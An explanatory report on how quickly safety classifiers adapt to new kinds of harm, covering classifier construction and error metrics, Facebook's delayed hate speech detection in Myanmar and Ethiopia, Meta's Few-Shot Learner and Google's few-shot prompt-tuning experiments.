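# How quickly safety classifiers can keep up with new kinds of harm

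## What a safety classifier does and where the delay arises

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels content as harmful or harmless, or assigns it to a category of harm such as threats, fraud or self-harm. Social platforms use safety classifiers to check posts, images and videos, and AI companies use them to check conversations with their models. On large services, they find most of the harmful content detected. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites YouTube's figure that automated systems were first to detect 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed in early 2023. The share depends heavily on the type of harm. At Pinterest in late 2022, fully automated tools accounted for 99% of spam removals but 3% of self-harm removals.

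When a new kind of harm first appears, usually no classifier can catch it reliably. The detection lag is the time from that first appearance until the harm is reliably detected in live use. Most of that time goes into steps that have little to do with computing.

### How companies build a traditional classifier

Building a safety classifier starts with a policy, a written rule defining which content is a violation. Published policies are often too short to settle hard cases, so some companies write longer internal guidelines with definitions, exceptions and examples. Human annotators use the guidelines to label thousands of items. Training then adjusts a model's parameters so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained model gives each new item a score, and the company sets a threshold above which an item is flagged.

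The classifier is trained without the policy text. It infers the rule from the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier. The old data may also need relabelling, and *Policy-as-Prompt*, a Spotify paper by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), notes that this is often impractical.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how a team at OpenAI built a classifier. The main difficulty was that harmful text was rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so annotators who read random traffic would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The team therefore used active learning. The current model scored a large pool of live traffic, and annotators received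 mostly items with high scores or scores near the middle, where its classifications were least certain. About 40% of the items chosen this way violated some rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For hateful threats, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%. A batch of 2,000 items, the size the team used in its experiment, would therefore contain about 13 hateful threats instead of probably none.

Active learning only works if the current model can already detect the harm a little. For categories where it could not, Markov and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate the first examples.

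A company can use the finished classifier to check what a user sends to an AI model (an input filter) or what the model sends back (an output filter). On a social platform, the classifier checks an item shortly before or after publication. If the score is very high, the platform may remove the item automatically; otherwise the item often stays up until a human moderator reviews it. This wait for review delays action on single items and is separate from the detection lag, which concerns a whole kind of harm.

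### Five stages of the detection lag

The lag divides into five stages:

1. Noticing the harm. Companies learn of new patterns from user reports, specialist teams and outside events. The signal is thin. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, describes failures in live use as sparse and feedback as occasional user reports. The date of first appearance often becomes clear only in hindsight, which makes this the hardest stage to measure.
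2. Defining it in a policy. Someone has to decide what counts, including the borderline cases. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to settle disagreements between annotators and auditors, and rewrote the instructions afterwards.
3. Gathering examples. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, call this a major bottleneck for new slang and coded hate speech, and speak of weeks of manual annotation. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has estimated months.
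4. Training and testing. Full retraining is expensive. The cheaper course, updating the existing model on the new harm alone, can damage what it already does: *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that optimising for a new threat may degrade detection of the old categories. A careful team therefore has to retest everything.
5. Deploying in every language and channel. Coverage means the harms, languages and channels in which a classifier is switched on and works. A classifier for English posts gives no protection in voice chat, or in a language where the company has not released it.

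The stages overlap, and teams return to earlier ones. The lag also has no clear end. According to Ofcom, services catch more violations and make fewer false accusations as a rollout proceeds, so when a classifier counts as "reliable" depends on the standard chosen. It may not meet that standard by the launch date a company announces.

### Measuring the errors

A classifier can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and several measures describe these errors. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Raising the threshold for flagging generally cuts false positives but also lowers recall.

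Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with F1 or AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Google's machine learning course describes it more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

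A high AUC does not guarantee good detection at the threshold in use. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study, tested a commercial safety classifier, Tuteliq Detect, on synthetic messages. For harmful gambling in English, the AUC was 1.000, which means the classifier scored harmful messages above harmless ones. The system still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages because the threshold for action was too high.

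Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for judging a safety classifier. If 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

### What a delay costs, and what haste costs

If a hypothetical AI service has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful in some new way, it has 1,000 such conversations a day. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is low but realistic, somewhat below the rate Markov and colleagues measured for hateful threats.

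At a constant rate of 1,000 harmful conversations a day and with no detection, a lag of six weeks lets through 42,000 of them and a lag of 180 days lets through 180,000. If the harm spreads as people copy it, more of the damage would come late in the period, and the difference between the two totals would be larger.

Now suppose the company launches a classifier with 80% recall. It catches 800 harmful conversations a day and misses 200. The false-positive rate applies to the other 9,999,000 conversations, and that is where the trouble comes from:

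| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Harmful conversations flagged per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99,990 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 800 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 800 | 44% |

If *b* is the share of content that is harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, precision depends mainly on *f*. Perfect recall in the first row would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1%.

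Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, and that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore every alarm. Human review of a classifier's flags has the same problem. At one minute per flag, reviewing the flags in the first row of the table would take about 210 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and more than 99% of what they read would be harmless.

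Tests can overstate a classifier's precision (the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful) when harmful messages are rare in real use, because researchers usually build test sets that are about half harmful. On Tuzhykov's English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), precision was 95.7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would fall to about 18% if 1 message in 100 were harmful, and to about 0.2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

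A faster launch should mean a higher false-positive rate, partly because the most useful harmless examples are near misses, which take time to collect. A team in a hurry will have few of these, though plenty of everyday messages. Tuzhykov's set included near misses that copied a harmful message almost word for word but left out the harmful element. The system flagged 5.8% of those and none of the unrelated everyday messages.

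Testing also takes data. The same system flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages in the payment fraud set, but a sample of that size is consistent with a true false-flag rate of up to 3.2%, which would mean 320,000 false flags a day on the invented service.

The choice might be between launching a classifier after 42 days with a 1% false-positive rate and launching it after 180 days with a 0.1% rate. In the 138 days between those dates, the early launch catches about 110,000 more harmful conversations but also flags nearly 14 million harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what a flag does. Launching early looks attractive if a flag sends the conversation to a slower, more careful second check, but it probably isn't worthwhile if a flag blocks the user, unless the harm is very grave.

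### Learning from a few examples, or from none

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples. It is possible because the model has already learned a language, and often other kinds of harm, so the examples only have to identify the new one. *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that has ample training data for *n* rules but only a few examples for rule *n* + 1, and aims to improve detection under that new rule. The team running the classifier cannot choose these examples, since they are whatever users or testers happened to run into. Few-shot learning shortens the third stage, gathering examples, but it helps less with testing, because a team that trains on its only five examples has none left to measure recall. The number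 of examples a team needs seems to be falling. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that Meta trained models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) on a few hundred examples, and that these often matched models trained conventionally on tens of thousands.

Zero-shot learning means applying a new category from its description alone, with no labelled examples. A large language model receives the policy and the item together and returns a verdict, so a new rule requires new text but no retraining. This removes most of the third stage and much of the fourth, but Kath and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive to run a large model over every post on a big platform. Palla and colleagues warn that switching a policy from paragraphs to bullet points can change the verdicts, and that checking whether a model applies a policy correctly often still means comparing its verdicts with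 human labels. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that take a written policy, found a deeper weakness. Many could spot a risky picture but did not consistently change their verdict when a different policy applied to the same picture. That suggests they rely on general signs of danger, which help least with a harm nobody has described before.

### Why low-resource languages wait longer

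A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples to train on. The shortage slows several stages. Fewer staff can read the reports, so new harms take longer to notice. The guidelines need to cover local slurs and context. Then someone has to find examples, and even ordinary text in a rare language is hard to collect because, as before, the base rate is so low. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits a calculation in which a language detector searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. With a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, it returns 9,900 of the right documents and 10 million wrong ones. Only a small fraction of the 9,900 contain harmful text.

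Markov and colleagues also had not rigorously tested OpenAI's 2022 classifier on text in languages other than English, which made up only about 5% of its training samples.

The gap between languages is not inevitable, though. Tuteliq Detect caught 92.6% of harmful messages written in Ukrainian and 88.6% in English, and did at least as well on Surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian that is little studied in research on harmful content. Real Ukrainian abuse may be harder to catch, because Tuzhykov's messages were all synthetic. In English, recall dropped to 67.9% on a small control set from a language model that had written none of the other messages. Still, results on 238 pairs of translated messages did not differ significantly between the languages, which is some evidence that a multilingual model can apply what it has learned in one language to another.

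### New harms and new disguises

Misinformation about Covid-19 was a new harm in 2020, and services had to write policies for it. Spelling "death" as "d3ath" is a new way to disguise an old harm. Because these are different problems, a lag measured on one is of little use for estimating the lag on the other.

When harmful content is disguised in a new way, the policy already covers it, so the second stage is unnecessary. Old labelled examples also remain partly useful, since a team can disguise them in the new way and keep the labels. Some repairs need no training. Kath and colleagues describe LLM-Sentry, a system in which human reviewers add new attack prompts to a reference collection. It targets jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak may be entirely new even when the policy has covered the harm behind it, such as instructions for a weapon,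 for years.

People who disguise known harms watch the classifier and try another disguise when one fails, so a team can respond quickly every time and still never finish. New harms appear less often, but each starts at the first stage, with no rule, no examples and possibly nobody looking for it. Coded slurs fall between the two. They express an old hatred that the policy already covers, but annotators will label the word harmless until someone learns what it means.

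## Facebook's hate speech detection in Myanmar and Ethiopia, and its Few-Shot Learner

Facebook's rules already banned hate speech when ethnic violence broke out in Myanmar and later in Ethiopia, so the company did not have to define a new harm. But for years it had no reliable classifiers, and very few reviewers, for the languages the posts were written in. Both cases are unusually well documented because UN investigators examined them and Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked many internal documents in 2021. In December of that year the company, by then renamed Meta, announced Few-Shot Learner, a system meant to cut the time needed to build a classifier from about six months to six weeks. The dates from the two countries allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay such a system could have removed.

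### Burmese

In August 2018, Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos on Facebook that attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, or other Muslims there. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been online for as long as six years. *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation* (Stecklow, 2018) quotes one of them, from December 2013, that urged readers to fight the Rohingya as Hitler fought the Jews. Facebook didn't need a new policy to remove that post, and a shortage of reviewers who spoke Burmese better explains why such posts stayed up. In early 2015, only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese, and before that most of the people checking Burmese posts spoke English.

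By early 2018 some 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown. In March a UN investigator said Facebook had "turned into a beast", and later that year UN experts reported that people had widely used it to spread hate speech against the Rohingya. In August a Facebook product manager admitted that the company had been "too slow" (Su (2018), in *Update on Myanmar*).

Su also gave the first useful numbers, reporting that Facebook itself found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, while users reported the rest. By the second quarter of 2018, the company's share was 52%. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) reports that it reached 63% in the third quarter, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items.

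Some detection without user reports therefore existed by late 2017, roughly four years after the post that Stecklow quotes. That estimate of the lag is rough because Su credits both software and extra staff for the increase, and neither Su nor Warofka says when a Burmese hate speech classifier launched. The true lag was probably longer, since a share of 13% is far from reliable detection.

Part of the delay had a technical cause that more labelling alone would not have fixed. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local system for displaying Burmese, while most software elsewhere uses the Unicode standard. The two systems can store the same Burmese word as different sequences of codes, so text in one may be nearly meaningless to a classifier trained on the other unless software converts it first. People with Zawgyi phones also had trouble reading Facebook's help pages, which is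 one reason the company received few reports in Burmese and was slower to notice harm and gather examples of it.

Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess its role in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people in the country, along with Facebook employees. It concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, but thought it was now taking the right steps. Warofka accepted the criticism on Facebook's behalf. By November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. It had also just extended automatic detection to violent and dehumanising comments, and it showed detected comments to fewer people until a reviewer had checked them.

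In 2020 Facebook still had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese, according to a leaked document described in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* (Culliford and Heath, 2021).

### Amharic and Oromo

Facebook had been warned about Ethiopia by 2019. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes meetings that year in which Ethiopian activists told the company's East Africa team that the platform was spreading harmful content and deepening the country's divisions. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia in December 2019 and later urged social media companies to give civil society a fast way to report dangerous posts.

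The murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa in June 2020 set off riots that killed at least 150 people, while calls for revenge spread on Facebook. The company translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only afterwards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Also in June, Facebook employees studied the data the company used to find abuse and noted "significant gaps" in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Civil society groups sent an open letter in July asking for urgent measures. Facebook answered in October that it had already deployed several. War broke out in the northern region of Tigray on 4 November.

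In 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, according to the document that Culliford and Heath saw. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities* summarises other leaked documents, which indicate that the company prioritised the two languages in the first half of 2021. By June it had classifiers for both. Facebook (2021) announced before Ethiopia's election that its software was now finding hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, though the classifiers may have launched some months earlier.

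The length of the lag depends heavily on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Time until June 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Activists' meetings with Facebook, 2019 | about 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Riots after Hachalu Hundessa's murder, June 2020 | about 12 months |
| Open letter, July 2020 | 10 to 11 months |
| Outbreak of war, November 2020 | about 7 months |

2019 seems the fairest date for when Facebook recognised the risk in Ethiopia. Ndegwa and Smith (2021), writing for the company in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, say Facebook moved the country into its highest risk category that year. The Council on Foreign Relations dates the decision to 2021, but Rest of World also reported in *Why Facebook keeps failing in Ethiopia* (2021) that the company had recognised its problems there as early as 2019. Facebook staff wrote in a leaked document that setting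 up enforcement can take up to a year after the company identifies a vulnerable country, but in Ethiopia it took longer.

Haugen said that Facebook usually added a new language under crisis conditions. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, makes the same criticism and says that Facebook moderated content in 70 of the more than 110 languages in which it operated.

Facebook disputed claims of neglect. Its spokesperson Mavis Jones told Reuters that native speakers were reviewing content in more than 70 languages and that the company cracked down on abuse abroad as hard as in the United States. Ndegwa and Smith called the work in Ethiopia "industry-leading" and pointed out that less than 10% of the population used Facebook. They also confirmed that, in November 2021, reviewers could handle only Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The software still detected hate speech only in Amharic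 and Oromo, and not in Tigrinya, the main language of the region at war. Amnesty International counts 85 languages in Ethiopia.

### A high proactive share can hide low recall

Facebook's main evidence of progress was the proactive share, the proportion of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. In Ethiopia, it removed 87,000 pieces of hate speech in the year to March 2021 and found about 89% of them proactively. Between May and October 2021, it acted on more than 92,000 pieces there and found about 98% of them proactively.

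Neither figure measures recall. Suppose a platform carries a million hateful posts and removes 1,000, of which its own software found 980. Its proactive share is 98%, but its recall is 0.1%.

The proactive share also rises when users report less. Among the countries that Facebook considered most at risk, people in Ethiopia were the most likely to give up on a report before finishing it. The 98% may therefore be partly due to a bad reporting form. The 89% is harder to explain, because much of the period it covers fell in 2020, when Facebook had no Amharic or Oromo classifier. Perhaps most of the removals came early in 2021, or other tools found the posts, or many of the posts were in other languages, but the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

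Monthly removals are slightly more informative. They rose from about 7,000 to about 15,000 between the two periods, but the later count includes Instagram, and there was probably more hate speech to find as the war went on.

In July 2021, Facebook's Amharic classifier flagged a post accusing Tigrayan civilians of helping rebels commit atrocities. An Amharic-speaking reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. In late October, however, an activist with more than 120,000 followers called on Ethiopians to rid their forest of "thorns", meaning their Tigrayan neighbours. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who reads Amharic, reported the post, but Facebook at first told her that it broke no rules. It stayed up for nearly 24 hours and was shared almost 900 times.

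During the war, people used "thorns", "weeds" and "daytime hyena" as terms for Tigrayans. These are hard for a classifier to recognize as hate speech because older training examples would contain them mostly in harmless senses, if at all. Ndegwa and Smith reported that Facebook had expanded its lists of slurs in the four main languages over the previous year. This helps with known terms, but the lists will always lag behind newly invented ones.

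In October 2021, local organisations that Facebook had chosen as trusted partners warned it about posts targeting Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, including in two video meetings. The company agreed only to monitor the posts, and attackers killed him outside his home on 3 November. Better detection would not have helped in this case, which gives Amnesty International's report its title, because Facebook already knew about the posts. A UN-appointed commission reported in 2023 that it had found indications of slow responses, too few staff and insufficient language skills at Facebook. Meta told Amnesty International that it disagreed with the organisation's findings and could not comment further because of pending litigation.

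The leaked documents also include a dispute about classifier coverage in India. Employees complained in 2021 that a lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers left much anti-Muslim content undetected. Jones replied that Facebook had had a hate speech classifier for Hindi since 2018 and one for Bengali since 2020, and that in 2021 both languages had also got classifiers that look for violence and incitement. Both accounts could be true if the existing classifiers had not learned to detect the posts employees were complaining about. Facebook added its second Hindi classifier about three years after the first, even though the two covered closely related harms. With dozens of languages and many kinds of harm, building a separate classifier for each combination would take a very long time.

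### How Few-Shot Learner works

Few-Shot Learner was Meta's attempt to replace many separate classifiers with a single model that could learn a new rule quickly. Meta AI's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) reports that each conventional classifier was trained on thousands or even millions of labelled examples.

Meta trained the model in three steps. The model first learned how language works from billions of general examples from open sources. It then trained on posts that staff had labelled over the years, including borderline ones that nearly broke a rule. Finally, it trained on condensed text explaining a new policy. The second step probably sets the system apart from an ordinary language model, because the model learns from borderline posts where rules tend to stop applying. That step also depends on old labels, and Facebook can't have had many in languages where it had hardly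 any reviewers.

In use, the model receives up to three inputs:

- the whole post, including its text, images and links
- information about the policy, such as a definition or labelled examples of what does and does not violate it
- further labelled examples as demonstrations, if anyone has collected them

Engineers can run the Few-Shot Learner in three modes. In zero-shot mode, they give it only a description of the policy. In few-shot mode, they add fewer than 50 examples. In what Meta calls low-shot mode, they fine-tune the model on a small number of examples, which adjusts its parameters as conventional training does.

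Meta AI acknowledged that models were a long way from being able to absorb dozens of pages of policy and know how to enforce them, so a person has to shorten the policy before Few-Shot Learner can use it. Exceptions and hard cases seem most likely to be lost in the process. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard have since attempted to absorb and enforce policies of that length.

Meta AI also proposed using the model to test draft policies. A policy team could run a proposed definition over real posts, review the near misses, and correct the wording before annotators start work. That would shorten the second stage of the lag as well as the third, though Meta AI described this as a possible use and gave no results.

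### Turning a label into a sentence

The central technique is entailment. One sentence entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. For example, "She sold her car yesterday" entails "She owned a car" but not "She bought a bicycle".

Meta's researchers used this relation to classify text. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "I am in love with these actors". A conventional classifier would learn to label the review "positive", but would represent that label only as a number. The entailment method replaces the label with a sentence, "This is a great movie", and the model predicts whether the review implies it.

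The same procedure works for a moderation rule, which is written as a sentence such as "This post discourages vaccination". The model takes that sentence and a post as input, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?", one of Meta's examples, and estimates the probability that the post implies the sentence. If the probability is above the chosen threshold, the system flags the post. The team can enforce a different rule by writing a new sentence.

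In symbols, let *x* be the post and *d* the sentence describing the label. The model turns the pair into a list of numbers *h*(*x*, *d*), and a final layer with weights *W* converts these into probabilities:

P(*x* entails *d*) = the "entails" component of softmax(*W* *h*(*x*, *d*))

Softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In conventional training, the final layer for a new category starts from random values, and eight examples are very little data to train it on. The entailment method has an advantage because *W* has already been trained on a large public collection of sentence pairs to distinguish "entails" from "does not entail", so the eight examples only have to adapt it.

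When there are several categories, each has its own sentence, and the model picks the category whose sentence has the highest probability. To train the model, Wang and colleagues paired each category's sentence with examples that belonged to it and an equal number drawn at random from the other categories. The drawback is that the model must process a post once per category, so 20 times for 20 rules, while a conventional classifier scores every category in one pass. Wang and colleagues suggest that a different model design could reduce the extra computation.

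### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on public datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. One dataset consisted of tweets that were either hate speech or harmless. Always guessing the commoner class would have given 66.8% accuracy. The table compares conventional fine-tuning with the entailment method, and with a version of it that skipped the earlier training on sentence pairs:

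| Examples per class | Conventional fine-tuning | Entailment method | Entailment method without sentence-pair training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 70.0% | 76.6% | 71.2% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| 32 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Full training set (3,000 tweets) | 94.3% | 95.1% | not reported |

With eight examples per class, the entailment method clearly beats conventional fine-tuning, but it is still only about 10 points better than guessing. With 32 examples per class, the advantage almost disappears. For this task, collecting 24 more examples of each class helped more than switching methods. A moderation team that can find 32 examples of a new kind of hate speech should probably do so, though they may be hard to find for a rare harm in a rare language.

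With eight examples, most of the benefit comes from the sentence-pair training. *Differentiable Entailment for Parameter Efficient Few Shot Learning* (2023) likewise found that models already adapted to entailment did far better than the same kind of model without that adaptation.

Accuracy also depended on the wording of the description. It was 76.6% with the default, "It is hate speech", and 83.2% with "This tweet contains offensive words". A team facing a new harm would struggle to know which description is best, since comparing them requires a labelled test set that it does not have yet. Even "It is peace and love" gave 74.3%, only slightly worse than the default, so the model was evidently learning much from the 16 tweets and little from the meaning of the description. That should lower expectations for the zero-shot mode, which has only the description. Ma, Yao and colleagues found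 huge differences in performance between datasets when models of this type had no examples to learn from, in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*.

Meta AI advertised an average improvement of 12% over earlier few-shot methods, and up to 55%. Wang and colleagues give the 12% average in their summary but 8.2% for the 15 tasks in their main results. The 55% is consistent with the result on the SNLI dataset, where accuracy rose from 52% with the best rival method to 81%. SNLI tests entailment, so a model that had just trained on entailment had an advantage. On the hate speech tweets, the gain over the best rival method was 5.6 percentage points, or about 8%.

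The multilingual results are the most relevant to Myanmar and Ethiopia. Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual model on a few English examples and tested it on translations of the English test sets. Its accuracy averaged 80.7% over seven tasks, against 61.9% for conventional fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from tasks such as judging film reviews. On hate speech, its accuracy was 72.9%, about six points better than always guessing the more common class. Translated English tweets are also easier to classify than real posts from these countries, because they contain none of the local slurs and allusions that made Amharic posts hard to catch.

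None of this measures Few-Shot Learner itself, which was trained on years of Facebook's moderation data and could process images as well as text. It may have done much better on the platform than the small research model did on tweets.

### How much of the lag it could remove

According to Neowin's *Meta's new Few-Shot Learner can detect misinformation with fewer or no examples*, Meta said the system could go from training to deployment in about six weeks, where earlier systems took as long as six months. In its own announcement, Meta AI wrote only "weeks instead of months". It also predicted that the time from drafting a policy to enforcing it would shrink by orders of magnitude, but going from six months to six weeks is a factor of about four.

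That speedup might have mattered in Ethiopia. If Few-Shot Learner had existed in July 2020 and had worked well in Amharic, a team that started on the day of the open letter would have finished in early September, about two months before the war. A six-month project started the same day would have ended in late January 2021, nearly three months into the war.

But it would have required someone to start in July. Counted from 2019, the lag in Ethiopia was at least about a year and a half, so a conventional six-month project would account for at most about a third of it, and for about an eighth of the four-year lag in Myanmar. Most of the remaining time passed before the company prioritized these languages, and a faster training method would not shorten that delay.

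Meta AI reported two live tests. In one, the system looked for posts that discouraged Covid-19 vaccination with misleading or sensational claims, such as the DNA example. In the other, it improved an existing classifier for posts that came close to inciting violence, for example "Does that guy need all of his teeth?" Both are good test cases, because few labelled examples of such phrasing would have existed. Meta compared prevalence, the percentage of content views that go to violating posts, before and after the rollout and said it had fallen. Meta gave no recall or false-positive rate for either test, in any language.

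The system's effect on hate speech is even harder to isolate, because Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* attributes the fall in prevalence to Few-Shot Learner together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the news feed.

Prevalence is also difficult to measure where the lag was longest, because people have to label a sample of what users see. When Facebook staff discussed measuring the prevalence of hate speech before Ethiopia's 2021 election, one employee wrote that the country had no coverage because it lacked reviewers. Unless that had changed by December, Meta could not have known whether the system was reducing hate speech in Ethiopia.

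Meta said that the system worked in more than 100 languages, but the announcement does not list them, and it describes tests in languages without much labelled data as still under way. A system can be said to work in a language that it handles poorly. A 2023 article in the AI Incident Database describes multilingual models that lack entire characters of the script used for Tigrinya. Such a model typically replaces each missing character with the same "unknown" symbol, so different words can become indistinguishable before classification begins. As an example of meaning lost between languages, the article notes that English speakers associate a dove with peace, but the Basque word for dove is also a homophobic slur. Tuzhykov's 2026 results for Ukrainian suggest that newer models can do better, although Ukrainian has far more digital text than Tigrinya.

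After the launch, the campaign group Global Witness took 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech that had appeared on Facebook and submitted them as advertisements. Facebook had already removed most of them as posts, so simple text matching might have caught those without any learning, but the company's checks still let hateful ads through. Global Witness told Meta, waited a week after its reply and submitted two more, and Facebook approved both, the NZ Herald reported. Meta said that the ads should not have been approved and that both machines and people make mistakes. The test shows that Amharic detection was still unreliable, at least for ads, a year or more after Facebook announced that it could detect hate speech in the language. It does not show that Few-Shot Learner failed, because the sample is tiny and Facebook may use different software to check ads and posts.

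It is unclear how long Meta used Few-Shot Learner, but the company later pursued the same aim through reinforcement learning, in models that PPC Land describes.

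## Google's experiment with five examples of a new rule

Meta gave no error rates for Few-Shot Learner, so its announcement doesn't show how much a classifier can learn from a handful of examples. In October 2023, Balashankar and colleagues at Google measured this on public data. They took a classifier trained on plenty of data for several safety rules, gave it five randomly drawn examples of a new rule, and tested how well it applied that rule.

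The classifier was PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on the old rules. PaLM is far behind current models, so the comparison between methods is more useful now than the scores.

The team used two datasets. Social Chemistry 101 contains everyday situations from online forums, and the classifier has to rate an action in each on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". In one item, the action is preventing someone from sleeping, and the situation is that a man's snoring threatens his marriage. The items fall into five groups by the moral principle at stake (harm, fairness, betrayal, degradation and authority), and the team treated each group as a rule. The other dataset consists of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group.

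For each dataset, the team trained on four rules and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every rule had been the new one. They also repeated the few-shot tests with five random draws of examples, since a moderation team can't choose its first examples.

### Prompt tuning and borrowed examples

The proposed method relies on prompt tuning, a technique that *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. In prompt tuning, engineers place a short series of extra lists in front of the text. Training adjusts only these extra lists and leaves the model itself unchanged. The extra lists work like an instruction, though they don't have to match real words.

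Balashankar and colleagues used a prefix made of 50 lists of 1,024 numbers, so training adjusted about 50,000 values instead of the model's 62 billion. This suits moderation because one copy of the model can apply many rules, each with its own prefix, and a new prefix can't damage the old ones. F1 on the old moral rules was 53.2 before the new prefix was added and stayed between 49.9 and 54.1 even with it switched on.

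But five examples are too few to train a good prefix. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) had found that PaLM needed about 80. With 80 examples, PaLM beat an older model trained on 24,000 at spotting offensive messages that people had written to fool a classifier.

Because five examples were too few, Balashankar and colleagues added more from the training data for the old rules. Their method picks the 100 old examples most similar to the five new ones and trains the prefix on all 105. The added examples already have labels, so they need no further annotation.

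The simplest version measures similarity by counting shared words and did about as well as one that compared sentences with a neural network. The matches can be loose. The snoring husband was one of the five examples for the harm rule, and the items borrowed for that rule included one about a wife embarrassed by a man's need for applause.

### What the classifier learned

The table shows results for four of the ten held-out rules. Results for moral judgements are F1 scores out of 100, and those for Wikipedia comments are AUC. "Similar" means that similarity is measured by shared words.

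| Method | Harm (F1) | Degradation (F1) | Toxic (AUC) | Threat (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched classifier | 31.0 | 16.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 31.9 | 18.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Prompt tuning on five examples | 31.6 | 16.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Prompt tuning on five examples and 100 random old ones | 31.5 | 19.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning on five examples and 100 similar old ones | 35.9 | 28.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
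| Prompt tuning on five examples and 100 similar old ones | 38.4 | 38.2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With the neural similarity measure, AUC on the toxic rule was 0.90. Both parts of the method seem to matter, because similar examples helped even with full fine-tuning, and prompt tuning made better use of them.

Adding random old examples did not help on the moral judgements, so the gain there came from choosing similar examples, not from having more data. The most likely explanation is that the five examples work as a search query for the old data most relevant to the new rule. The benefit of borrowing more examples levelled off quickly. On harm, F1 was 33.4 with ten borrowed examples, 38.4 with 100 and 38.8 with 1,000.

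On the Wikipedia comments, prompt tuning on five examples raised AUC on the toxic rule from 0.72 to 0.80, with a standard error of 0.03, and several other methods using only five examples also beat the untouched classifier. These results contradict Balashankar and colleagues' statement that no such method improved on that classifier. The statement is roughly true of the moral judgements, where most of the gains were small.

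The advertised gain of 9 to 13 points of AUC is measured against the best five-example method for each rule. The gain over the unmodified classifier was 14 to 20 points, and five examples alone could provide between a fifth and a half of that.

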